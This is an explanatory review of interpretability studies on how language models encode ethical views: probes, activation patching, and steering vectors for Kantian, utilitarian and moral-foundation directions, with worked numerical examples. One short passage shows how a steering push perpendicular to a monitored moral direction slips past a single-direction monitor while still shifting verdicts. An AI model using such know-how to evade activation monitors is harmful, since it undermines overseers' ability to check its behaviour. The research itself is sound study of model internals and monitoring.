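The researchers ran 54 moral prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used Transluce, an interpretability platform, to list the neurons with unusually strong activations. Seventeen prompts were dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics, and six were role-playing scenarios. The other 31 were versions of the trolley problem, in which you can save five people by sacrificing one. Fifteen of these changed how you divert the trolley, for example with a lever, a bribe or a military order, and sixteen changed who the people were. The researchers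 counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word such as "moral", "duty" or "harm", but excluded 88 neurons as false matches.

About 5% of the listed neurons were ethical by this rule in every group of prompts, but they tended to appear earlier in the lists for trolley prompts. The first ethical neuron came third in the list for a typical trolley prompt and ninth for a typical prompt in the other two groups. Ethical neurons were also about four times as common in the top ten for a trolley prompt as in its whole list.

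Much of this result depended on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. It was in the top ten for all 31 trolley prompts. When Dasdan and colleagues treated it as non-ethical, the first ethical neuron typically ranked sixth or seventh instead of third, and the fourfold excess shrank to about twofold.

This neuron seems to respond to the kind of dilemma in which utilitarianism comes up, whatever the model then recommends, so an auditor might be wrong to call it a utilitarianism neuron. The model recommended sacrificing the one person in only 19 of the 31 trolley prompts. It recommended against it once, when the five were wealthy and the one was homeless, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 11. These answers match the neuron's activations only loosely, because the two come from separate runs of the same prompts.

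The neuron could also be responding to the model's own words. Transluce's list combines activations from the prompt and the answer, and an answer that declines to choose may still discuss utilitarianism at length. The study ran each prompt only once per measurement, made no comparison with non-moral prompts, and didn't change any activations, so its results don't establish whether the neuron influences the recommendation.

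Moral vocabulary in the prompt does not explain the ranking, though. A request to rank five moral foundations, such as care and fairness, is full of moral words, but its first ethical neuron ranked 78th, while the trolley prompts contain few moral words. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that concrete harm to identifiable people brings ethical neurons to the top. They list exceptions, including an abstract question about the United States' role in the world, for which the first ethical neuron ranked second.

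### How reliable would a detector for one view be?

Suppose a company wants to know how often its model argues from a particular ethical view. It trains a detector that catches 90% of such answers and wrongly flags 2% of unrelated ones. The view is rare and turns up in 100 of every 10,000 answers. Another 2,000 answers argue from a neighbouring view, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of those. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on what else is in the pile:

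| Answers tested | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the view, 100 unrelated | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| 100 from the view, 9,900 unrelated | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 100 from the view, 2,000 from the neighbour, 7,900 unrelated | 90 | 758 | 11% |

All three rows use the same detector. It looks excellent in the first row, which is a typical balanced test. Just making the view rare reduces the share of correct alarms to 31%, because the detector wrongly flags 2% of the many answers that don't express the view. In the last row, the neighbouring view causes 600 of the 758 false alarms. If the company treated every alarm as correct, it would believe that the view appeared in about 8% of the answers, when the true figure is 1%.

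Counting only the most confident alarms reduces errors on borderline cases, but the probes that Xu and colleagues tested were often confident when they were wrong about another category. If a stricter threshold catches 60% of the target answers and flags 0.1% of the unrelated ones, but still flags 20% of the neighbouring view's, it produces 60 correct alarms and about 408 false ones. Only 13% of the alarms are then correct.

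Training the detector with neighbouring views among the negative examples should help more. The scans that compared moral nihilism with four other ethical views resemble this, and their precision was 0.96. If half of the 200 test statements were nihilist, that precision means about 3% of the others were wrongly flagged. At the same rates, 10,000 statements of which 100 were nihilist would produce 79 correct flags and about 300 false ones, so roughly four out of five flagged statements would not be nihilist.

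## Do different ethical views affect answers through the same internal signal?

A probe can detect an ethical view in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information when it answers. Suppose a model has two activation units, and its score for "acceptable" is twice the activation of the first. Questions about rules give the activations (1, 3), and questions about consequences give (1, −3). A probe on the second unit can always tell the two kinds of question apart, but the score is 2 for both. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information in the activations and see whether the answer changes.

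### Ablation, patching and substitution

Ablation removes information. To ablate a direction $v$ of length 1, researchers subtract the part of the activation vector that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

In the example, ablating the second unit changes nothing, so the model did not use it. In a real model this result would be less conclusive, because the model may hold another copy of the information elsewhere.

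Patching moves information from one run to another. Researchers record an activation while the model reads one text, then paste it into the same place while the model reads a second text. If the score is +6 for the first text, −4 for the second, and +3 for the second with the pasted activation, the patch has recovered

$$R = \frac{3-(-4)}{6-(-4)} = 0.7$$

of the difference.

Substitution compares how two directions affect a model's answers. Researchers push the model's activations along the direction for deontology, measure how much its answers change, and then push equally hard along the direction for utilitarianism instead. If the answers change just as much, one direction can substitute for the other.

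This can happen even when the two directions are not close. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for deontology and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for utilitarianism have a cosine similarity of only 0.36, but if answers depend on the first unit alone, equal pushes along either direction have the same effect.

Substitution can also be unequal. Suppose answers to utilitarian questions still depend on the first unit alone, but answers to deontological questions depend on the first unit plus half the second. The deontology direction moves the deontological answers by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, while the utilitarian direction moves them by 0.6. Both directions move the utilitarian answers by 0.6. The deontology direction can therefore fully replace the utilitarian one, but the utilitarian direction has only 60% of the deontology direction's effect on deontological answers.

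### Information that does not reach the answer

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a real case of unused information in *Decoded but Unused* (2026). They compared two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google: the base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. They took 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and told each one in both a sympathetic and a condemning tone. They then asked each model for a verdict and subtracted its raw score for "No" from its raw score for "Yes".

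| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the tone | 92% | 97% |
| Rise in the Yes-minus-No score when the telling is sympathetic | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Cosine similarity of the tone direction and the Yes–No direction, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe reads the tone almost equally well in both models, but only the tuned model's verdict depends on it.

Interventions on the tuned model support this. At layer 20, pasting the activation from the condemning version into a run on the sympathetic one recovered 89% of the difference in score. The reverse patch recovered 52%. These figures leave out 17 dilemmas where the tone made little difference. Replacing the outputs of ten attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention module) with averages cut the effect of tone from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads did not reduce it.

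The base model presumably uses the tone to predict how a story continues, so "unused" is a bit strong. It may also not process the prompt as a request for a verdict. The experiment shows that the tone does not affect the Yes-or-No answer.

In the tuned model, the tone direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.16 with nine other pairs of approving and disapproving words, such as "good" and "bad" or "True" and "False", compared with 0.04 for neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". So moral tone seems to contribute to a fairly general signal of approval. If ethical views contribute to the same signal, they could affect answers in similar ways even when a probe can distinguish them.

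### A shared subspace for endorsement

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan report something like this in *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, from a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability at the machine-learning conference ICML. They examined how 13 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, represent six moral systems. Two possibilities were that each system would have its own subspace and that all six would share a single axis from rejection to endorsement.

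They found a structure in between. The part of the moral signal that affects answers lies in one low-dimensional subspace, which they associate with endorsing or rejecting an act. Each ethical system has its own direction there, but one system's direction can replace another's, though how well this works depends on the target. The three-unit example above has both properties.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan found that steering changed how much a model endorsed acts about as fast as it changed which moral system the model emphasised. Steering a model towards more utilitarian reasoning may therefore also change how much it approves of acts.

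A defence that monitors a single moral direction can also miss an attack along a perpendicular direction in the same subspace. In the example, (0.41, −0.31, 0.86) is perpendicular to the deontology direction, so a monitor for deontology would not detect a push along it. That push would still raise the first unit, which raises the score for "acceptable".

The abstract gives no effect sizes, no number of dimensions and no measure of how unequal the substitutions are, so "substitute" could mean that one direction reproduces 95% of another's effect or only 40%.

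How the researchers built the directions also matters. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, by Xu and Sun, describes them as coming from contrasts between frameworks. (It also lists the workshop paper under a different title and gives the number of models as eleven.) If each direction were one framework's average activation minus the average for all six, the six directions would add up to zero. Their effects on any linear readout would also add up to zero, so they could not all push answers towards endorsement. If all six can substitute for one another, either the directions also contain a contrast between approval and disapproval, or their effects are not linear.

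### Are rules and consequences separate?

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, reports what looks like the opposite result, that models keep two aspects of a moral question separate. Shi took scenarios from three public benchmarks and followed each with a question about whether the action was acceptable. The question either cited a social rule or asked about the outcomes for those involved. The correct answer was "acceptable" for half the questions of each kind.

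This gave four equal groups of 180 training examples. Shi trained one probe to tell the two framings apart and another to tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, and used each probe's weights as a direction. These are the correlations in three instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Framing probe with framing | Framing probe with verdict | Verdict probe with verdict | The two probes with each other |
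|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.02 |

The last column gives correlations between two readings across examples, not angles between directions, so it doesn't support Shi's conclusion that the directions are orthogonal. Shi balanced the four groups, so framing and verdict are uncorrelated in the dataset, and any two probes that track them this closely must give nearly uncorrelated readings. For Qwen, the verdict probe's correlation with framing was 0.02. Together with the first three figures in Qwen's row, this already limits the correlation between the two probes' readings to between about −0.18 and 0.27.

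It is also somewhat uncertain what the framing probe measures. On 32 hand-written items with new phrasing, it got 19 right (59%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five, and a simple keyword search got 75%. On neutral prompts, the probe's output did not predict whether the model would reason from rules or consequences. Shi claims only that the models distinguish two ways of asking, not that they have adopted a moral theory.

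### What happens when Shi pushes along the framing direction?

Shi steered Qwen by adding the framing direction to the activations at the last token of the prompt, then measured the score for words like "acceptable" minus the score for words like "unacceptable". The largest vector added was about 14% of the usual length of the activation vector.

A push towards consequences raised the score by 2.03 for rule-framed questions whose correct answer was "acceptable". This is a large effect, slightly more than the standard deviation of the shifts (Cohen's *d* = 1.03). Across both framings, the average rise for questions with this correct answer was 2.24. The groups are the same size, so the score for the consequence-framed questions must have risen by about 2.46. The push therefore moved both kinds of question towards "acceptable" by similar amounts. Shi notes that it raised the score in all four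 groups.

Steering with the same strength along the verdict direction shifted the score for these questions by only 1.11, so the framing direction had twice as much influence on the verdict.

Steering along a direction can change the verdict even when that direction carries no information about it. Let $s$ be +1 or −1 for the framing and $p$ be +1 or −1 for the verdict, and suppose a model's two activation units hold $p$ and $2s - p$. The units add up to $2s$, so the activation along the direction (1, 1) identifies the framing exactly and does not depend on the verdict. But if the answer depends on the first unit, a push along (1, 1) raises that unit and makes the answer more favourable.

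Shi argues against the idea that the framing direction merely makes the model more accepting. In ten hand-written pairs, the rule-framed and consequence-framed questions about the same scenario have opposite correct answers. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from 40% to 70% but changed none of the answers to the consequence-framed ones. Shi argues that a general push towards acceptance would have changed both. This isn't convincing, because such a push changes only answers that are close to the decision boundary, and Shi suggests that the model was already too confident about the consequence-framed questions for steering to change them. The whole difference also comes from only three answers.

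Another test of independence was whether the order of the two directions mattered when they were applied at different layers. It mattered less than for most of 100 random pairs of directions, but it mattered even less for about eight of those pairs, so this is weak evidence that the two are independent.

Ablating either direction had almost no selective effect. Shi suggests that the model holds the information in several places. Another possible explanation is that Qwen makes little use of these directions unless it is steered along them. The verdict probe got every benchmark test item right, while the model's own answers were 61% correct before steering. Either Qwen has information about the right answer that it doesn't use, or the probe detects some trace of how the items were made. For the framing probe, Shi notes that such traces could arise because the two framings are not balanced within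 each benchmark.

Shi compared the framing direction with random directions, which had less than half its effect at a somewhat lower strength. But as Xu and Sun point out, Shi did not use a competing framing as a control.

### Care, fairness and loyalty

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides people's moral concerns into a few kinds, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These are topics of concern, not theories of what makes acts right, so a utilitarian and a deontologist can both object to cruelty, which falls under care.

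In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these topics in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, many written by a language model and checked by people. They computed a direction for care by averaging the activations for the care scenarios and subtracting the average for scenarios about other foundations or about breaches of social convention. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

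All 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation showed some separation at the best layer. The standardised distance between the moral posts and the comparison texts ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random post about the foundation outscores a random comparison text 55% of the time at the smallest distance and 69% at the largest. Yu and colleagues call the foundations highly separable, which overstates the weaker results.

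They also used sparse autoencoders to find features that resembled each direction. In the Llama models, the resemblance was strongest around layers 15 to 19. In Qwen2.5-7B it was high in early and late layers, and in a larger Qwen model it peaked near the final layer. Some foundations split into narrower features. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, care split into separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

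In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering along the foundation's direction changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the steering strength. The researchers then steered with the sum of the ten features most similar to each direction, and in 17 of 20 comparisons this had at least as much effect as the full direction. But selecting features by similarity makes their sum partly a filtered copy of the direction, so the second result is not independent of the first.

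The main results compare each direction only with the score for its own foundation, so they do not show whether steering towards care also changes the score for fairness. Steering did change answers outside the moral questionnaire, on politics and general values, in line with the known link in people between conservatism and a concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

### When in training does the signal appear?

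Developers usually turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one in two steps. They first train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for answers that people or other models prefer (preference learning).

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* finds that the endorsement subspace already exists in base models, and that supervised fine-tuning reshapes it more than preference learning does. If this is right, a developer who wants to change how a model represents ethical views should look first at the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

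Yu and colleagues also find moral structure in base models, but the effect of later training depends on the model family. In Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning made the care foundation easier to separate, raising the standardised distance by 0.35. In Qwen2.5-7B, it made all five foundations harder to separate. Tuning likewise made questionnaire answers about 3.5 times as responsive to steering in Llama-3.1-8B and about 20 times as responsive in Mistral-7B, but two to four times less responsive in all four Qwen models.

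At most two combinations failed the test for a proportional response to steering, so at least 33 of the 35 combinations with base models passed it. This seems to contradict the result for Gemma, where the base model held information about tone but did not use it in its verdicts. The studies used different models, information and questions, which may explain the disagreement, but their methods also differed. Konrad and colleagues varied the text, while Yu and colleagues added a vector to the activations. Adding a vector along a moral direction may change a base model's answers even if ordinary texts rarely move the activations in a way that affects the answer.

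The Gemma comparison includes only the first and last stages of training, so it cannot show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference learning caused the difference.

### Do the findings conflict?

Endorsement, framing, topic and moral system are largely different variables. For example, a model might be asked whether it is acceptable to lie to the police to protect your brother. Endorsement is whether the answer is yes. Framing is whether the question mentions a rule against lying or the effects of the lie. The topic is loyalty. The moral system is the reasoning that leads to the answer. A deontologist and a utilitarian might both say the lie is wrong, the deontologist because it breaks a duty and the utilitarian because it lets a dangerous man go free.

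A model could therefore have one subspace for endorsement, a separately readable direction for framing and several directions for topics. Shi's steering results fit a shared endorsement signal quite well, since steering along the framing direction made answers more favourable under both framings.

The findings would conflict if a direction for framing or for one moral system changed verdicts without going through the endorsement subspace. Removing that subspace from Qwen2.5-7B and repeating Shi's steering would test this. The framing direction works through endorsement if the steering no longer changes verdicts, but if it still does, framing affects the answer by at least one other route.

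The evidence for the shared subspace comes from three researchers, who also wrote the study of probe transfer. Xu also co-wrote the later steering paper. The studies by Shi, by Yu and colleagues, and by Konrad and colleagues share no authors with this group or with one another. But all three used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so their results are not fully independent despite the separate authorship.

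None of the three tested moral nihilism, and the abstract on the shared subspace does not mention it. Nihilism would be hard to represent with an endorsement signal, because nihilists deny that acts are either right or wrong. A model that can only answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable" will probably express this view as "acceptable", so steering it towards nihilism could look like steering it towards approving of everything. Asking separately whether an act is right and whether it is wrong would distinguish the two. More endorsement should raise the score for "right" and lower the score for "wrong", while more nihilism should lower both.

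## Does steering a model towards one ethical view deliver that view?

If a model mentions everyone's welfare more often after someone adds a utilitarian steering vector, it may have become more utilitarian, or it may just be talking about ethics more. In the second case, a vector for a rival view might have the same effect. Xu and Sun tested this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* by scoring every answer for both Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. Their Kantian and utilitarian vectors changed the answers in nearly the same way, while a plain instruction to apply one view raised that view's score and lowered the other's.

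### How to build a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with pairs of texts that differ in the property one wants to steer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions $x_i$, each with an answer $y_i^+$ that fits some outlook and an answer $y_i^-$ that does not. They recorded the model's activation vector $a$ for both answers, subtracted one from the other and averaged over all $n$ questions:

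$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

Xu and Sun contrasted instructions instead of answers. They gave a model a moral dilemma and asked for a decision with brief reasons, then repeated the request with an instruction to apply a named ethical view, which they defined in the prompt. The steering vector is the difference between the two prompts' activation vectors at the last token, averaged over many dilemmas.

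Take a model with three activation units. For one dilemma the neutral instruction gives (1, 0, 2) and the Kantian instruction gives (4, 1, 2), a difference of (3, 1, 0). For another dilemma the difference is (3, 1, 2). The average, (3, 1, 1), is the Kantian vector. To steer, one adds a multiple of it to the activation vector $h$ while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation vector of (2, 2, 2) becomes (3.5, 2.5, 2.5). A negative $\alpha$ steers the other way. Yu and colleagues used the same formula to steer along moral foundations such as care. Xu and Sun first scale each steering vector to length 1, so that $\alpha$ sets the length of the vector added. They call the average difference's original length its natural norm, which is √11, or about 3.3, in the example.

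Subtraction removes what the two prompts share, such as the dilemma, and keeps every difference between them. A Kantian instruction differs from a neutral one in specifying Kant's ethics, but also in specifying an ethical view at all and in being longer.

### The usual checks

People who build steering vectors normally compare the steered answers with unsteered ones and with answers under a random vector of the same length, and check that the effect is reliable. Tan and colleagues measured how fast a model's preference for the intended answer rises as $\alpha$ grows, a slope they call steerability. Steerability varied a lot between questions on the same topic. For several of their 40 datasets, the vector reduced the model's preference for the intended answer on almost half of the questions.

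Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which steering vectors work. They divided the squared length of a vector by the spread of the activations within the two groups of texts it came from. This ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets, including datasets on utilitarianism, cultural relativism and virtue ethics.

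A vector can pass all these checks without being specific to the view it is named after. If most of the Kantian vector encodes a request for ethical reasoning in general, it will still be long compared with the spread, outperform a random vector and reliably raise the Kantian score. Bhattarai and Alhanai scored each vector only on its own dataset, so their results cannot show whether the utilitarian vector also steered the models towards virtue ethics.

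### An early attempt with one label per answer

In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) steered Gemma-2B, a small open model, on a single dilemma, whether to report a parent who has committed a crime. One steering prompt stated that only moral duties matter, and the other that only consequences do. The method measures how similar the dilemma's activations are to those of each steering prompt, then multiplies the dilemma's activations by 1 plus the difference between the two similarities, instead of adding a vector. For example, if the similarity is 0.6 to the duty prompt and 0.4 to the consequence prompt, steering towards duty multiplies the activations by 1.2.

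Tlaie intervened on each of the model's 18 layers in turn and sampled five answers each time. Two larger language models assigned every answer to one of eight ethical schools. Steering towards consequences produced more answers labelled utilitarian, and steering towards duties had the corresponding effect, mostly at early and late layers. In the examples Tlaie prints, the model recommends reporting the parent in every condition, and only its reasons change.

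Giving each answer a single label discards information about how strongly it applies each view. Suppose an unsteered answer deserves scores of 0.5 for deontology and 0.4 for utilitarianism, and the steered answer deserves 0.7 and 0.8. The label changes from deontology to utilitarianism, although the steered answer applies both views more strongly. The first version of the paper also compares steered answers only with unsteered ones. According to Xu and Sun, the published version adds a comparison with another steering method, which moved more answers into schools it was not targeting, but this comparison also relies on single labels.

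Tlaie directly contrasted a prompt about duties with one about consequences. Both prompts involve some kind of moral reasoning, so this shared component largely cancels out, which is an advantage over a contrast with a neutral instruction.

### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun compare each vector with one they built the same way for the rival view. They used 64 dilemmas from two public benchmarks to build the vectors, four more to settle the details, and eight new ones for the main test. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B.

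Each model has 48 vectors at layer 20 of 32, one for each combination of two views, two benchmarks, two samples of dilemmas from each benchmark, two positions for the instruction (before or after the dilemma) and three methods. The methods use the average difference described above, the main direction of the differences, or the weights of a probe. The choice of method hardly matters, because the directions from the other two have cosine similarities of at least 0.97 with the average difference.

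A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, graded every answer for both views. For each view, it gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for using that view's standard, applying it to the situation and basing the conclusion on it. The score is the sum divided by six, so it runs from 0 to 1. An answer earns no points just for naming Kant or reaching the verdict a Kantian would reach.

Let $Y_t(q)$ be the score for the target view $t$ under some intervention $q$, and let $\Delta_t(q)$ be the change from the unsteered score. The rival view is $\bar t$. Selectivity measures how much more an intervention raises the target than the rival:

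$$\mathrm{Sel}(q) = \Delta_t(q) - \Delta_{\bar t}(q)$$

Specificity compares the two vectors on the same score:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_{\bar t})$$

Here is a made-up case in which steering looks successful:

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20, which a random vector probably would not do, but the utilitarian vector raises the same score by 0.18. Specificity is only 0.02 for both vectors (0.70 − 0.68 for the Kantian vector and 0.67 − 0.65 for the utilitarian one).

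Xu and Sun report the average specificity over the two views because one vector may be stronger than the other. If the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.2 and the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.1, the specificities would be +0.1 and −0.1, even though neither vector favours its own view. Their average would correctly be zero. The average specificity always equals the vectors' average selectivity towards their own views, because the unsteered scores cancel out.

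In a small sample, a small measured difference is weak evidence that there is no real difference, so Xu and Sun set a margin in advance. The margin is 1/12 (about 0.083), equal to half a point on one of the grader's three criteria. They conclude that a pair of vectors falls short of this margin only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference is below it. Ordinary prompting serves as a positive control, because the test would be useless if even an explicit instruction failed to separate the two scores.

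### Instructions separate the two views and vectors do not

Prompting passed easily. In the main test all the vectors fell short of the margin, with every recipe and at both positive strengths that Xu and Sun tried. They then repeated the test on 24 further dilemmas with the average-difference vectors at the greater strength. These are the results for all 32 dilemmas together:

| Model | Selectivity of prompting | Average specificity of the vectors (95% interval) | Pairs with identical answers |
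|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.81 | 0.021 (0.006 to 0.037) | 5% |
| OLMo | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.012 (−0.005 to 0.030) | 8% |
| Qwen | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.001 (−0.012 to 0.014) | 33% |

Where the second column has a range, the lower figure is for instructions that only name the view, and the higher figure is for instructions that also define it. The vectors achieve less than 3% of what an instruction achieves.

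The last column counts the cases where the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same answer word for word. No grader can score two identical texts differently, so this evidence doesn't depend on the grading. However, it gives only a loose upper bound on specificity. If a third of the pairs are identical, the average specificity cannot exceed two thirds, which is far above 1/12.

Weak steering may explain some of the identical answers. The greater strength in the main test was only a sixth to a half of the natural norm, and the scores barely moved. In Qwen, most of the identical answers also matched the unsteered answer. But in Llama and OLMo, nearly all of them differed from it, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way.

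The main test also shows that a small trial can mislead. On the four dilemmas used to settle details, three settings met Xu and Sun's rule for a useful vector, raising the intended score by 0.09 or 0.10. On the eight new dilemmas, the same settings lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07.

### Could any pair of vectors pass?

Perhaps no vector of this kind could pass such a strict test. To check, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way and had the answers graded for both tones. They also ran the ethical vectors at one and two times their natural norm. Average specificity was as follows:

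| Pair of vectors | Multiple of natural norm | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, from instructions that name the tone | 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Ethical views, from instructions that name the view | 1 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ethical views, from instructions that define the view | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Tones, from instructions that name the tone | 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
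| Ethical views, from instructions that define the view | 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

At twice the natural norm, the tone vectors exceed the margin in every model and have 25% to 40% of the effect of tone instructions. Each vector moves the answers towards its own tone. The method can therefore work, which makes its failure with ethical views informative.

The contrast is less sharp at the natural norm. The tone vectors come from instructions that only name the tone, so they are best compared with the ethical vectors built from names alone, and the gap between those is only 0.02 to 0.05. Xu and Sun give no result for the name-only ethical vectors at twice the norm. The last two rows therefore provide most of the support for the claim that tones separate and ethical views do not, and those rows compare slightly different kinds of vector.

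OLMo is the exception among the ethical results, with 0.12 and 0.14. However, in both cases the utilitarian vector *lowered* the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it more. At twice the norm, the edits also damaged the coherence or accuracy of OLMo's answers beyond the limits Xu and Sun had set. In Llama, one pair at layer 26 reached 0.09, but pairs at neighbouring layers did not.

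Tones may also be easier to steer than ethical views, because an answer can hardly be cheerful and gloomy at once but can easily appeal to both duty and welfare. Xu and Sun give an example in which a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or fake evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer mentions both dishonesty and harm to an innocent student, and scores 0.83 for both views. Instructing the model to reason as a Kantian changes the scores to 1.00 for the Kantian view and 0.00 for the utilitarian one. Nearly all of that gap comes from dropping the utilitarian reasons. A steering vector would also have to suppress the rival view, but both vectors left the two scores at 0.83.

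### What the two vectors share

Any two vectors $v_K$ and $v_U$ split exactly into a shared component and a specific component:

$$s = \frac{v_K + v_U}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{v_K - v_U}{2}$$

so that $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$. For the shifts (3, 1) and (1, 3) in the earlier two-unit example, $s$ is (2, 2) and $d$ is (1, −1).

How much of each vector is specific depends only on the angle between them, provided they have the same length $r$. If their cosine similarity is $c$, then

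$$\|v_K - v_U\|^2 = r^2 + r^2 - 2r^2c = 2r^2(1-c)$$

Since $d$ is half of this difference, its squared length is a quarter of that, $r^2(1-c)/2$. The specific component's length as a fraction of the whole vector's is therefore

$$\frac{\|d\|}{r} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

At a cosine similarity of 0.875, the specific component is √0.0625 = 0.25 times as long as the vector and accounts for about 6% of its squared length. The shared component accounts for the other 94%, because $s$ and $d$ are perpendicular when the two vectors are equally long. In the three models, the average cosine similarity was between 0.85 and 0.90, which puts the specific share between 5% and 8%. For the tones, it was between 0.2 and 0.5, which would put the specific share between 25% and 40%.

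A vector labelled Kantian can therefore have little distinctively Kantian effect. Pushing a model four units along $v_K$ moves it about one unit along $d$, the direction that distinguishes Kantianism from utilitarianism, and nearly four units along $s$, the direction they share. One could discard $s$ and push harder along $d$ alone, but that is a different intervention with its own drawbacks.

Using a different benchmark, or moving the instruction from before the dilemma to after it, changed the vectors more than switching the ethical view did. Kantian and utilitarian vectors built from the same dilemmas had similarities of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for vectors of the same view built from different benchmarks. The component specific to each view is small but real, since it is far larger than the one produced by randomly swapping the Kantian and utilitarian labels.

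### Is the shared part a request for an ethical view?

Xu and Sun consider whether the shared component encodes ethical justification in general, a request to apply some framework, or just the presence of extra text. To find out, they ran the construction dilemmas under several more instructions.

Extra text explains little of the overlap between the ethical vectors. A paragraph of the same length about a non-moral subject produced a direction with a cosine similarity below 0.55 to those vectors, and adding it to the activations left both scores unchanged. An instruction to apply an ethical framework, without naming one, produced a direction much closer to the shared component. The vectors for three further views (virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism) contained the same component, which dominated at every layer. Xu and Sun had predicted each of these results before extracting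 the activations.

The component shared by the ethical vectors might be better described as a request to "answer from the standpoint I have specified" than to "apply an ethical view". Its cosine similarity with the component shared by the economic and legal perspective vectors was about 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for optimistic and pessimistic tones. This fits the idea of a request better than that of moral justification, which an economic perspective does not need.

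The shared component is not neutral either, because answers moved towards the Kantian view when Xu and Sun added it on its own. The shift was between a seventh and a third of what prompting achieves. Part of it comes from disturbing the model at all, since a random vector of the same length produces a Kantian shift about a tenth the size of prompting's, by lowering the utilitarian score without changing the Kantian one. The shared component's effect clearly exceeds the random vector's only in OLMo, by 0.13 at its natural norm and 0.28 at twice that. One possible reason is that a request for a framework encourages talk of principles, which a grader could easily credit to Kant, but nobody has tested this.

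*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between a vector's name and its effect. Adding a direction for the category "moral" to 14 models raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points when the prompt asked what kind of matter something was, as the direction's name suggests. When the prompt asked for a judgement, the same direction made the judgements more negative for both moral and non-moral examples. A test with only the first kind of prompt would have missed this second effect.

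### Why does an instruction work so much better?

A steering vector averaged over many dilemmas might lose details that matter for the one at hand. To avoid this, Xu and Sun took the last prompt token's activations from a run with the Kantian or utilitarian instruction and patched them, at every layer, into a run with the neutral instruction. At that token, the model is then in exactly the state that the Kantian or utilitarian instruction would have produced, and it predicts the same next word. Yet the answer that followed was hardly more Kantian or utilitarian. The average specificity was at most 0.02 in any model, and the two patches often led to identical answers.

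This is probably because a model draws on its prompt each time it generates a word. A real instruction includes tokens that spell out Kant's theory, which every new word can draw on, whereas the patch leaves a neutral request in the prompt and alters only one token, whose influence soon fades. Ordinary steering does act on every new token, but it applies the same vector each time.

If this is right, a single activation vector at the end of the prompt does not fully represent the ethical view. Low specificity at one site is then only weak evidence that the model as a whole fails to distinguish the two views, and the success of prompting shows that it does distinguish them.

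### Weak points in the evidence

Only the main comparison used all 32 dilemmas. The tone test, the stronger edits and the patching used eight, and their intervals are wide. For example, the interval for Qwen's pair of definition-based ethical vectors at the natural norm runs from −0.07 to 0.10, which includes both zero and effects above the margin. All three models are small, and a larger one might separate the views more clearly.

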